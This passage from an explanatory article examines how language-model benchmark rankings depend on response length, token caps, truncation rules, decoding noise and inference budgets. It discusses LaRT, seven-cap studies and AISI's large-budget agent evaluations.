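| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 8,333 | 3 | 3 |

They attribute the change at the top to the Instruct model's greater use of test-time compute. The direction fits the derivation, but the size is puzzling. Instruct's chains were 15% longer on average, a difference of 0.136 in log length. With φ = 0.7, this makes it about 0.19 standard deviations slower, enough to make up for only 0.27 of a correct answer. Making up for a whole answer would take a difference of 0.72 standard deviations.

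The two models must therefore have been closer than their scores suggest, or further apart in speed than their mean lengths suggest. The first is possible because IRT and LaRT give more weight to problems that separate strong models from weak ones, so 15 correct answers can be worth barely more than 14. The second is possible because LaRT uses the logarithm of each length, so a few very long chains can raise a model's mean length without making it much slower by this measure. The two methods also estimate the problem parameters separately, which alone could reverse the order of two nearly tied models.

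Longer chains don't always lead to a higher rank. Qwen3-32B solved as many problems as Instruct and wrote 41% more. By the same calculation, the extra length should be worth about two thirds of a correct answer, but Qwen3-32B ranked lower, presumably because it missed problems that counted for more. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that LaRT automatically balances difficulty, time requirements and discrimination.

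None of these differences is large enough to establish which model is best. A score near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and each problem counts for only 3.3 points. If the problems are interchangeable, the lead on the ability scale is 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.32. The researchers also generated the answers at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model's output partly random, so running the test again could easily reverse the order. They acknowledge that tiny changes in estimated ability can change ranks drastically, and they compare LaRT with IRT on abilities rather than ranks.

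Longer tests allow firmer conclusions. On MATH500, for example, LaRT's 95% confidence intervals for Instruct and Nvidia's AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B don't overlap, and Instruct is more able.

### Whether LaRT measures ability better than IRT

Xu and colleagues point out that LaRT uses the same equation for the answer as ordinary IRT, so it doesn't change what ability means. LaRT uses length as further evidence about ability, and they do not argue that a language model deserves a reward for writing more. If the correlation is real, ignoring length discards information.

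Their formula for precision supports this. The precision of an ability estimate is I + 1 without lengths and I + 1/(1 − ρ²) with them, which is higher whenever ρ isn't zero. With ρ = −0.8, adding lengths lowers the standard error by about 7% when I = 10, from 0.30 to 0.28, and by less than 1% when I = 100. In their simulations, LaRT's advantage over IRT also shrank as the test grew from 20 problems to 200, and as ρ moved from −0.8 to −0.2.

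On real data, LaRT came out ahead in most of the comparisons.

| Comparison | IRT | LaRT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in predicting unseen answers | 0.269 | 0.183 |
| Variance of ability estimates between parts of MATH500, summed over configurations | 2.34 | 2.01 |
| Error in discrimination, estimated from 50 configurations | 28.8 | 3.9 |
| Error in discrimination, estimated from 75 configurations | 5.5 | 5.7 |
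| Error in discrimination, estimated from 100 configurations | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The first row comes from a test that pooled the 100 problems in AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25. Xu and colleagues estimated the problem parameters from 100 configurations and set aside 28 others. In each of five rounds, they estimated the ability of each of these 28 from 80 problems and predicted its answers to the other 20, so that the five rounds covered all 100 problems. LaRT's error was 32% lower on average and lower in every round.

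More precise ability estimates can't explain an improvement of that size. If 80 problems provide information of about 30, adding the lengths reduces the standard error of ability by only about 3%. The improvement probably comes mostly from better estimates of the problem parameters, which plain IRT can get badly wrong with few language models. A problem's estimated easiness grows without limit if every model solves it, and its estimated discrimination does the same if every model above average solves it and every model below average fails. Xu and colleagues say this is why IRT's estimates from 50 configurations were unusable.

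The lengths help with this, but so does giving the item parameters a joint distribution, as van der Linden's model does, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Plain IRT with a similar distribution over its item parameters would have been a stronger baseline, and the lead in prediction might have been much smaller.

Mean absolute error also rewards overconfidence, which squared error would not. If a configuration has a 70% chance of solving a problem, predicting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, but predicting certain success gives 0.30. A method can therefore improve its score by making more extreme predictions, even if they are less realistic.

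The second row shows what Xu and colleagues call validity. They randomly divided MATH500 into five parts of 100 problems, estimated every configuration's ability on each part, and measured how much the estimates varied. LaRT reduced the variance by 14%, even though ρ is weakest on this benchmark. Psychometricians would call this reliability, because it shows whether a method gives consistent results, not whether it measures the right thing. A score based only on response length would also be consistent, since a wordy model is likely to be wordy on all five parts.

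Xu and colleagues also compared the methods in adaptive testing. Every configuration first answered ten problems, and a computer then chose each later problem to be the most informative for that configuration. For most numbers of problems answered, LaRT's ability estimates were closer than IRT's to those from the full set. This comparison too mainly measures how quickly the estimates settle. Lengths settle quickly, so including them would help the estimates settle sooner, whether or not the final values put the language models in the right order.

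A stronger test would use an outside measure, as Goldhammer and colleagues did when they checked timed and untimed scores against reading comprehension. For language models, the outside measure could be accuracy on several thousand new problems. If LaRT's ranking from 30 problems predicted the order on the large test better than IRT's did, its use of length would be much better justified.

### Long chains and wrong answers

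Xu and colleagues recognise that a long chain of thought can also lead to a wrong answer. One cause is that some models repeat themselves until they reach the token cap, so the researchers had already applied a mild repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse earlier tokens.

But the difficulty is built into LaRT. Like van der Linden's model, it assumes conditional independence, so the lengths affect the ability estimate only through the speed parameter τ. A language model that reasons at length on the problems it solves therefore gets the same credit for length as one that does so on the problems it fails, provided their lengths imply the same speed. Qwen3-32B failed 16 of the 30 AIME25 problems, and its long chains on those counted in its favour as much as its long chains on the ones it solved. A statistical model that allowed time and accuracy to be related on each problem,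 as the later psychometric models do, could treat the two cases differently.

The token cap is another complication, because LaRT treats a chain cut off at 10,240 tokens as if it had ended on its own. Qwen3-32B averaged 8,333 tokens, so truncation may have affected many of its answers. If it would have solved some of those problems with more tokens, crediting its length could bring the ranking closer to the one at a higher cap. But LaRT can't distinguish a model that was about to finish from one that was making no progress, so any such improvement would be due to chance.

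Research on reasoning length gives other reasons to doubt that a longer chain means greater ability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Time-for-Accuracy*, found that longer chains help mainly when they add useful steps that depend on earlier ones. They distinguished these steps from redundant ones by deleting parts of the chain. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When More Is Less*, argue that the best length depends on the task's difficulty and the model's capability, and that thinking beyond that length (often called overthinking) makes results worse. If they are right, an extra thousand tokens could be a good sign in one language model and a bad sign in another, but LaRT has only one ρ for all of them.

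A short chain is also ambiguous, because the model may have done the same work in fewer words, which is speed in van der Linden's sense, or done less of the work. LaRT measures both as speed. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) point out in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* that when a prompt or setting shortens a model's reasoning, the model may only have stopped sooner. They therefore compared paired runs of the same question at matched points in the reasoning.

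### Tokens as a unit of time

Xu and colleagues counted the tokens in each chain with the model's own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so token counts are not comparable across models the way seconds are across students. If one tokenizer produces 15% more tokens than another from the same text, the model using it looks 15% slower. Instruct's mean length exceeded Thinking's by the same percentage.

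Models also differ in how much computation they use per token. The "A3B" in the names of two of the Qwen3 models means they use about 3 billion of their 30 billion parameters for each token, while Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion and so needs roughly ten times as much computation per token. On AIME25, Qwen3-32B wrote 1.6 times as many tokens as the Thinking model, so it used something like 16 times as much test-time compute. LaRT's speed measures how few tokens a model writes and doesn't account for how much computation or time it needs.

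The assumption of lognormal lengths is less of a concern. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues analysed 14,301 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the lengths followed a different family of distributions, which fitted even better with a separate component for the longest responses. But when Xu and colleagues simulated data that broke their assumptions about both answers and lengths, LaRT still ranked abilities more accurately than an IRT model with the correct equation for the answers. That simulation was fairly easy because the lengths averaged about 800 tokens with random variation of only about 28, and ρ was −0.8, which made length an unusually good guide to ability.

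A bigger problem is that a language model may not have a single speed. Some of the best models in the study wrote short chains for easy problems and long ones for hard problems. The estimated speed of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, for example, fell sharply as the benchmarks became harder. Fitting each benchmark separately partly allows for this, but MATH500 contains both easy and very difficult problems. A model that adapts well to difficulty could get the same estimated speed, τ, as one that always writes a moderate amount. Xu and colleagues say the equation for length needs refinement.

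### How the pool affects the ranking

Because ρ is estimated from the whole pool, the order of two language models can depend on which others the researchers include. Suppose model X is 0.10 ahead of model Y in ability according to their answers, Y is one standard deviation slower, and I = 10. If ρ is −0.8, the threshold is 0.22 and Y overtakes X, but if ρ is −0.5, the threshold is 0.07 and X stays ahead. Some newer models reach higher accuracy with fewer tokens, and adding enough of them could weaken the correlation or make it positive. If it became positive, LaRT would favour short chains.

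Ordinary IRT estimates also depend on the pool of models, because the problem parameters are estimated from that pool. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, explain that estimates from tens or hundreds of language models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but doesn't add another independent test taker. They also warn that the available models are not a random sample of any population, and that related models can violate the independence assumption.

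Many of the 138 configurations in LaRT's data are closely related. Most of the models appear twice, once with each prompt. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 20 of the 82 models on the main list, and at least seven more are versions that other organisations built from Qwen models. The effective number of independent test takers is therefore well below 138, so the estimate of ρ is less certain than it would be with 138 independent ones.

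IRT can't separate two language models that solve exactly the same problems. Xu and colleagues see separating such models as a future use for LaRT, because the best models now solve nearly everything on many benchmarks. With a negative ρ, LaRT would rank the model with the longer chains of thought first. Van der Linden doubted that a much faster person should count as merely equal to someone with the same score, but LaRT would rank the faster person lower in this case.

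LaRT's ranking may be the best guess about which model would do better on similar problems if each kept writing at its usual length. It is the wrong ranking for a user who pays by the token, and it may also be wrong for a comparison at a common budget. If a model solves more problems when it writes more, limiting it to the length the other model uses would lower its accuracy, while LaRT raises its estimated ability. Researchers can measure this loss by running the model again with a different token cap.

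## Four open models at seven token caps

Rodrigo Guedes de Souza and Alison Panisson ran an experiment of this kind in August 2026. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, they gave four open models the same questions under seven token caps, which doubled from 64 tokens to 4,096. The models were Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.3 70B, Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B (B stands for billion parameters). The questions came from the benchmarks GSM8K (1,319 grade-school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Each model answered every question once at every cap, for a total of 56,476 answers.

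The researchers prompted the models to reason step by step and then give a final answer on a separate line. The prompt didn't mention the cap, so the models couldn't adjust the length of their responses to fit it. If a response reached the cap, the researchers marked it wrong.

### The leader at each cap

The table shows the two most accurate models at four of the caps. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally accurate.

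| Benchmark | Cap | First | Second | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | 0.10 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | < 0.001 |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | Qwen-3 32B, 91.7% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 21.3% | LLaMA-3 8B, 13.5% | < 0.001 |
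| MATH-500 | 512 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 49.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 30.0% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | < 0.001 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | 0.11 |
| GPQA | 256 | LLaMA-3 8B, 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 4.5% | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | 0.03 |
| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | 0.002 |
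| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | 0.89 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. It tests whether those questions split between the models more unevenly than coin tosses would. On GPQA at 512 tokens, the published figures imply that LLaMA-3 8B solved 29 questions that LLaMA-3.3 70B missed, and missed 14 that the larger model solved.

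LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS clearly switched order on GSM8K. LLaMA led by 14 points at a cap of 256 tokens and trailed by about 17 at 4,096. Some of the gap at 4,096 may come from formatting, because the grader looked for the answer after a particular marker, but that wouldn't explain why the order changed.

On MATH-500, the leader changes only once, and GPT-OSS's final lead isn't significant. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the results when it reports reversals with p < 0.01 on all three benchmarks. Still, LLaMA-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS by 15 points at 1,024 tokens and had lost that lead by 4,096.

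The GPQA results at low caps show very little about scientific knowledge, even though the smallest model comes first. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right. LLaMA-3 8B led at 512 tokens with 21.2%, so all four models scored below that rate. A model that finished 85% of its answers and guessed every time would also score about 21%. The lead may be luck, since its p-value is 0.03 in a table of twelve tests. At 4,096 tokens, the gap between GPT-OSS and LLaMA-3.3 70B is two questions.

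### What a cap does on its own

Truncation alone can produce a reversal like the one on GSM8K. Suppose a model writes exactly the same answer whatever the cap, so a lower cap only cuts off more of the long answers. If lengths follow a lognormal distribution, as in van der Linden's model, and are unrelated to correctness, then

P(correct within b) = p × Φ((ln b − ln m)/s)

Here b is the cap, p is the model's accuracy without a cap, m is its median answer length, and s is the standard deviation of the log lengths. The Φ term is the share of answers that finish within the cap. For a single question, ln m is the question's time intensity β minus the model's speed τ. For a whole benchmark, s also includes the variation in answer length between questions.

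Wrong answers often run longer than right ones. The formula still works if m and s describe only the correct answers.

For example, model A might have p = 0.70 and m = 2,000, and model B might have p = 0.80 and m = 6,000, with s = 0.8 for both. At a cap of 4,000 tokens, (ln 4,000 − ln 2,000)/0.8 is 0.87, so A finishes 80.7% of its answers and scores 0.70 × 0.807, or 56%. B finishes only 30.6% and scores 24%.

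| Cap | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 1% |
| 2,000 | 35% | 7% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 24% |
| 8,000 | 67% | 51% |
| 16,000 | 70% | 71% |
| 32,000 | 70% | 79% |

B takes the lead at just under 15,000 tokens, two and a half times its median length. If its median were 3,000 instead of 6,000, it would take the lead at about 5,800.

A and B write the same answers whatever the cap, which only determines how much of their output counts. This is therefore not a speed–accuracy tradeoff, unlike the case of Eva and Finn, whose curves crossed because each would have performed differently at another speed. Whenever the more accurate model also writes longer answers, a low enough cap will rank it second.

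On GSM8K, raising the cap from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved LLaMA-3.3 70B's accuracy by about one percentage point and GPT-OSS's by nearly 16. At 512 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B was already close to its maximum accuracy, while GPT-OSS still had many unfinished answers.

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, offer a way to separate the effect of cutting answers off from the effect of reasoning briefly. When they lowered Qwen3-4B's cap from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, its average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its answers hit the lower cap. They also trained two versions of the model to reason more concisely. Under the higher cap, these versions averaged about 1,900 and 2,000 tokens and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. An average of about 2,000 tokens per problem was therefore enough to nearly match the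 original model's accuracy, as long as the model could finish reasoning.

Graders also treat truncation differently. Only 6.7% of the responses in the capped run finished, yet 31.9% were marked correct, so the grader presumably accepted answers that appeared in unfinished reasoning. Under Guedes de Souza and Panisson's rule, all of those would count as wrong.

### Counting only finished answers

A truncated answer counts as a failure, but it is "a failure that the model may not have committed" (*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, 2026). In the seven-cap study, truncation affected Qwen-3 32B most because it writes a long passage of reasoning before its visible answer. Even with a cap of 4,096 tokens, it hit the cap on 59.7% of GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for LLaMA-3.3 70B.

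*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* addresses a similar problem in models that judge solutions. A judge that uses its whole token budget on thinking gives no verdict, so a sound solution can fall short of a majority of approvals. The paper recalculates the scores with every unfinished judgment counted as an approval, which gives an upper limit on how much the token cap lowered them.

By the same calculation, Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on GPQA could be anywhere from 23% to 87%. It finished about 80 of the 198 questions and, going by the published figures, got between 46 and 55 of those right. The lower bound applies if it would have failed every unfinished question, and the upper bound if it would have solved them all.

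Calculating accuracy from finished answers alone favours whichever model the cap cuts off most, because models tend to finish the questions they find easy. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Model C finishes everything and gets 47 easy and 20 hard questions right, or 67%. Model D finishes all the easy questions and gets 45 right, but it finishes only ten of the hard ones and gets three right. On finished answers alone, D scores 48 out of 60, or 80%. That is well above C's score, although D did worse on the easy questions and solved a smaller share of the hard ones it finished.

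Guedes de Souza and Panisson recognise this bias and also compare the models on the questions that all four finished. In the example, these are the 60 questions D finished. If C got four of the ten hard ones right, it would lead by 51 to 48.

This is fairer but still biased. D probably finished the ten hard questions that suited it best, so comparing the models on those questions favors D over C. The set also contains too many easy questions. At 4,096 tokens, all four models finished 71 of the GPQA questions. GPT-OSS got 85.9% of those right, but only about 31% of the other 127.

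On the 71 questions, GPT-OSS scored 85.9% and Qwen-3 32B scored 64.8% (p < 0.01). Qwen largely determined which questions were in the set, which should have biased the comparison in its favor, so GPT-OSS's lead is more convincing.

On MATH-500, GPT-OSS comes first at 4,096 tokens when every question counts, but Qwen-3 32B comes first, with 86.7%, on the questions that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led because it completed more answers, not because it reasoned better. They may be right, but counting only the questions that all four finished favours Qwen, so this result can't settle the matter. Raising the cap until Qwen finishes would show whether they are right.

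### Six models with up to 256,000 tokens

Zeng and colleagues let six newer models write up to 256,000 tokens per problem, which was in effect no limit for mathematics problems. They then rescored the same answers at lower caps, marking an answer wrong if it was longer than the cap. Only truncation varies between caps, so no model's accuracy can fall as the cap rises.

The table gives the percentage of 1,288 problems that each model solved. The problems came from AIME 2025, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the AMC, an American competition easier than the AIME.

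| Model | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 256K | Mean tokens at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 0.1 | 7.8 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 55.9 | 80.0 | 92.2 | 18,099 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6.9 | 31.1 | 58.6 | 73.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 4,844 |
| Hunyuan3 | 22.4 | 35.7 | 46.3 | 60.6 | 70.7 | 81.5 | 89.6 | 12,384 |
| Qwen3-Next | 7.6 | 27.7 | 42.8 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 8,619 |
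| GLM-Air | 2.4 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 49.6 | 71.7 | 86.1 | 89.0 | 12,125 |
| Step-Flash | 25.8 | 40.9 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 87.3 | 13,907 |

Qwen-3.6-Plus is last at every cap up to 32K and first at 256K. Step-Flash is first at 1K and 2K and last at 256K. The ranking at low caps is far more certain than the ranking at high caps. At 4K, nearly 38 points separate the best model from the worst, but at 256K all six are within five points, and Qwen-3.6-Plus beats Gemini-3-Flash by only 11 problems.

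Zeng and colleagues found that models with shorter answers generally coped better with low caps. Step-Flash also coped well, although it wrote more tokens on average than four of the other models. Its answer lengths varied widely, from an average of 4,502 tokens on MATH-500 to 31,432 on the AIME. Interpolating between the table's columns suggests that it had produced half of its eventual correct answers within about 2,400 tokens, compared with about 11,000 for Qwen-3.6-Plus. The formula for the effect of a cap therefore uses the median and spread of answer lengths instead of the mean.

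Rescoring also doesn't account for how a model might change its approach if told about the limit. A rough comparison is possible for one of the six models, Gemini-3-Flash. When the researchers asked it to think for at most 2,048 tokens, it solved 35.1% of the problems, compared with 31.1% after rescoring at 2K. The instruction recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the cap.

A low limit can also make a much stronger model look worse than a small one. With the same instruction, Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 54.4% of the problems and averaged 1,586 tokens. A version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained to be concise, solved 62.7% and averaged 1,476 tokens. The averages were close, but the small model had a cap of 8,192 tokens, so it could finish the occasional long answer. With the same cap, Gemini solved 88.0%, and its score on the AIME rose from 10% to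 80%. It needed only about 1,000 more tokens per problem on average, but needed them on the hard problems. Zeng and colleagues report both results and do not claim that their models match Gemini.

Curves also cross on programming problems. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) tested open models on the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B-A22B did better than OpenAI's gpt-oss models with shorter token limits, but the gpt-oss models overtook them with longer ones. The Qwen model stopped improving at about 48,000 tokens, while the gpt-oss models wrote more on difficult problems and kept improving up to their limits.

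### Accuracy that falls as the cap rises

The formula implies that raising the cap never lowers a model's accuracy. But Guedes de Souza and Panisson found questions that a model answered correctly under one cap and wrongly under a higher one. Such questions made up 3.6% to 25.8% of the total, depending on the model and benchmark. When they counted only finished answers, the range was roughly 3% to 19%, with the highest rate for LLaMA-3 8B on GPQA. They call this overthinking and describe it as a genuine failure of reasoning.

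Their own design makes that explanation doubtful. The prompt didn't mention the cap, and they set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely token at every step. In principle, this method, called greedy decoding, always gives the same output for the same prompt. If an answer finishes within 1,024 tokens, a cap of 4,096 should produce the identical answer, with no extra tokens to derail the reasoning.

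Something other than the cap must therefore have changed the answers. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 32B went from right to wrong on 11.7% of the questions, but on only 3.3% after the researchers excluded truncated answers. The difference comes from questions that the model answered correctly under one cap but ran out of tokens on under a higher one, which is impossible if it writes the same text both times.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers round after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, the order of the additions depends on which other requests are in the same batch. If two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

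Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this matters. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups that varied in processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one case, the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%. With the common 16-bit number format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the set-ups. For the model that Guedes de Souza and Panisson call LLaMA-3 8B, the standard deviation on MATH-500 was 0.94 points, and it fell to 0.13 points with 32-bit numbers, which need less rounding.

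A standard deviation of 0.94 points measures only the net change in accuracy, so the variation behind it could still explain changes on up to 19% of the questions. If 10% of answers change from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same.

LLaMA-3 8B's results on GSM8K fit this account. The researchers counted 550 cases in which it finished with a correct answer under one cap and a wrong answer under a higher one. One question can supply several cases, one for each pair of caps. Yet the model's accuracy was 68.7% at 1,024 tokens, 68.1% at 2,048 and 67.0% at 4,096, a fall smaller than the margin of error, so many answers must also have changed from wrong to right. The model also ran on three companies' services, whose hardware and software may differ by more than the set-ups that Yuan and colleagues compared. LLaMA-3 8B accounts for 712 of the 1,193 cases in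 the study.

Noise would also explain two other findings. Between 86% and 94% of the affected questions were affected in only one of the four models. The researchers take this as evidence that each model overthinks in its own way, but random changes would also rarely hit the same question in two models. Most of the changes happened at caps of 1,024 tokens or more, where most answers finish and there are more correct answers that could become wrong.

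These results don't rule out overthinking. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sampled many answers to each question from three Qwen3 models and compared long and short answers to the same question. Length made little difference to accuracy on questions that a model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct answers and lower for much shorter or longer answers.

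Those long answers may be wrong because the model went wrong early and kept searching, in which case the length didn't cause the error. The same problem arose with Ines, whose slow answers were less accurate because distraction caused both the delay and the errors. He and colleagues come closer to a causal test by training a small Qwen3 model to write less. Its accuracy improved on a notable share of the questions it had previously solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Some of that improvement could be chance, because a model tends to do better the second time on questions where it happened to do badly the first time. The best sign of overthinking is a fall in overall accuracy that is too large to be noise, and the two open models whose accuracy declined after 12,000 tokens on AIME problems may be an example.

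### How far one run can change the order

If rounding alone can change so many answers, a ranking from a single run needs a check. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) provides such a check for 20 reasoning models on four mathematics competitions with 30 questions each. Each model answered every question 80 times with ordinary random sampling, in which a model sometimes picks a less likely token, and once with greedy decoding.

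Their reference ranking orders the models by mean accuracy over all 80 samples. With that much data, the choice of ranking method hardly matters. Of the 71 other methods they tried, including IRT models and voting rules, 19 to 34 gave exactly the same order, depending on the competition.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ (unrelated to the τ for speed). If there are no ties, it is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means complete agreement and 0.8 means that 10% of pairs are reversed. The table shows how well a ranking from one answer per question agreed with the reference ranking.

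| Competition | One random sample (average) | One greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| HMMT 2025 (Harvard and MIT) | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BrUMO 2025 (Brown University) | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Twenty models form 190 pairs, and a single random sample on 30 questions puts roughly 20 of those pairs in the wrong order, even though the models, questions and settings are the same. Pooling the four competitions raises the agreement to 0.865, which still leaves about 13 pairs reversed. These counts reflect only the randomness in the answers. The reference ranking uses the same 30 questions, so the comparison doesn't measure how the order would change with 30 new ones.

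Greedy decoding removes the deliberate randomness, but its ranking agreed less well with the reference than a typical random sample's did on all four competitions. The difference could be due to chance on AIME 2024 and BrUMO, but on HMMT, the hardest of the four, the greedy ranking's agreement was about three standard deviations lower. Hariri and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding explores too little on hard problems, where random sampling sometimes finds another route to the answer. If so, greedy decoding hurts some models more than others.

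They also tried using the greedy answers to steady a ranking based on one random sample. This reduced the ranking's variation from sample to sample by 16% to 52%, but it moved the HMMT ranking further from the reference. When they pooled all four competitions, agreement fell from 0.865 to 0.786.

This kind of noise can't explain the large gaps in the seven-cap study. McNemar's test allows for random changes in individual answers, and a swing of about 30 points on 1,319 questions is far larger than one unlucky run would produce. But the test can't detect a bias that favours one model throughout, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson used greedy decoding at every cap. With random sampling, the caps at which the models' ranking changes could differ, especially on GPQA, where the order depends on a few questions.

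## Frontier models given up to 100 million tokens

Few mathematics problems need more than tens of thousands of tokens, but an AI agent that writes software or explores a computer network can use millions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied runs of this length. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run.

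| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Token cap per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 5 million |
| Cyber CTFs | Short security exercises | 71 | 50 million |
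| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network | 1 (32 steps) | 100 million |

The main experiment compared three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on the first five benchmarks, using the same harness for all six models. The cybersecurity results came from AISI's earlier tests and cover ten models on the short exercises and five on The Last Ones.

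These budgets count all the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent typically rereads its history at every step, so 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens even if the agent writes very little. In the main experiment, each step was also limited to 16,000 reasoning tokens, so a larger budget let a model take more steps but not think for longer at any one of them. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older part with a summary.

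A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, the harness returned only a confirmation that it had saved the answer. In the other half, it showed whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. Each model made five runs per task under each condition. To save tokens, the harness also stopped a run when three submissions in a row meant the same thing.

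### A success curve that cannot fall

McFadyen and colleagues summarise each run with a function of the tokens used so far:

S(t) = s if t ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

Here s is the run's best score, and κ (kappa) is the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Averaging S(t) over many runs gives a cumulative success curve. If three of four runs at a task first submit a correct answer after 200,000, 1 million and 6 million tokens, and the fourth never does, the curve rises to 25%, 50% and 75% at those three points.

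The curve can't fall, because a later mistake never cancels an earlier success. If a model submits the right answer after 200,000 tokens and later replaces it with a wrong one, the run still counts as a success at every larger budget, although a user who took the final answer would get the wrong one. This kind of curve therefore could not have shown the decline after 12,000 tokens that *When More Thinking Hurts* found on AIME problems.

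With feedback, the cumulative curve matches what a user would get if they could check every answer. Without feedback, it assumes that somebody else can pick out the right submission. In a footnote, McFadyen and colleagues say they rescored the no-feedback runs using only the first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. The main findings about larger budgets held under all three scoring rules, but a model that often abandons good answers will look better on the cumulative curve than in use.

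The curve's results for many budgets also come from one long run, much as Zeng and colleagues rescored long answers at lower caps. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, points out that this matches separate runs only if a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The next table compares each benchmark's usual budget in published evaluations with its budget in the study. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

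| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

For the two large gains, the spread across models (±10.4 and ±11.0) was nearly as big as the average gain, so some models gained far more than others. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks, so each task changes a model's score by 8.3 points.

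The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because of where the table starts. Published evaluations of TerminalBench use limits equivalent to between 932,000 and 7.3 million tokens, and the table starts from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the software benchmarks by 10 million. Only the most generous evaluations of software engineering already allowed enough tokens.

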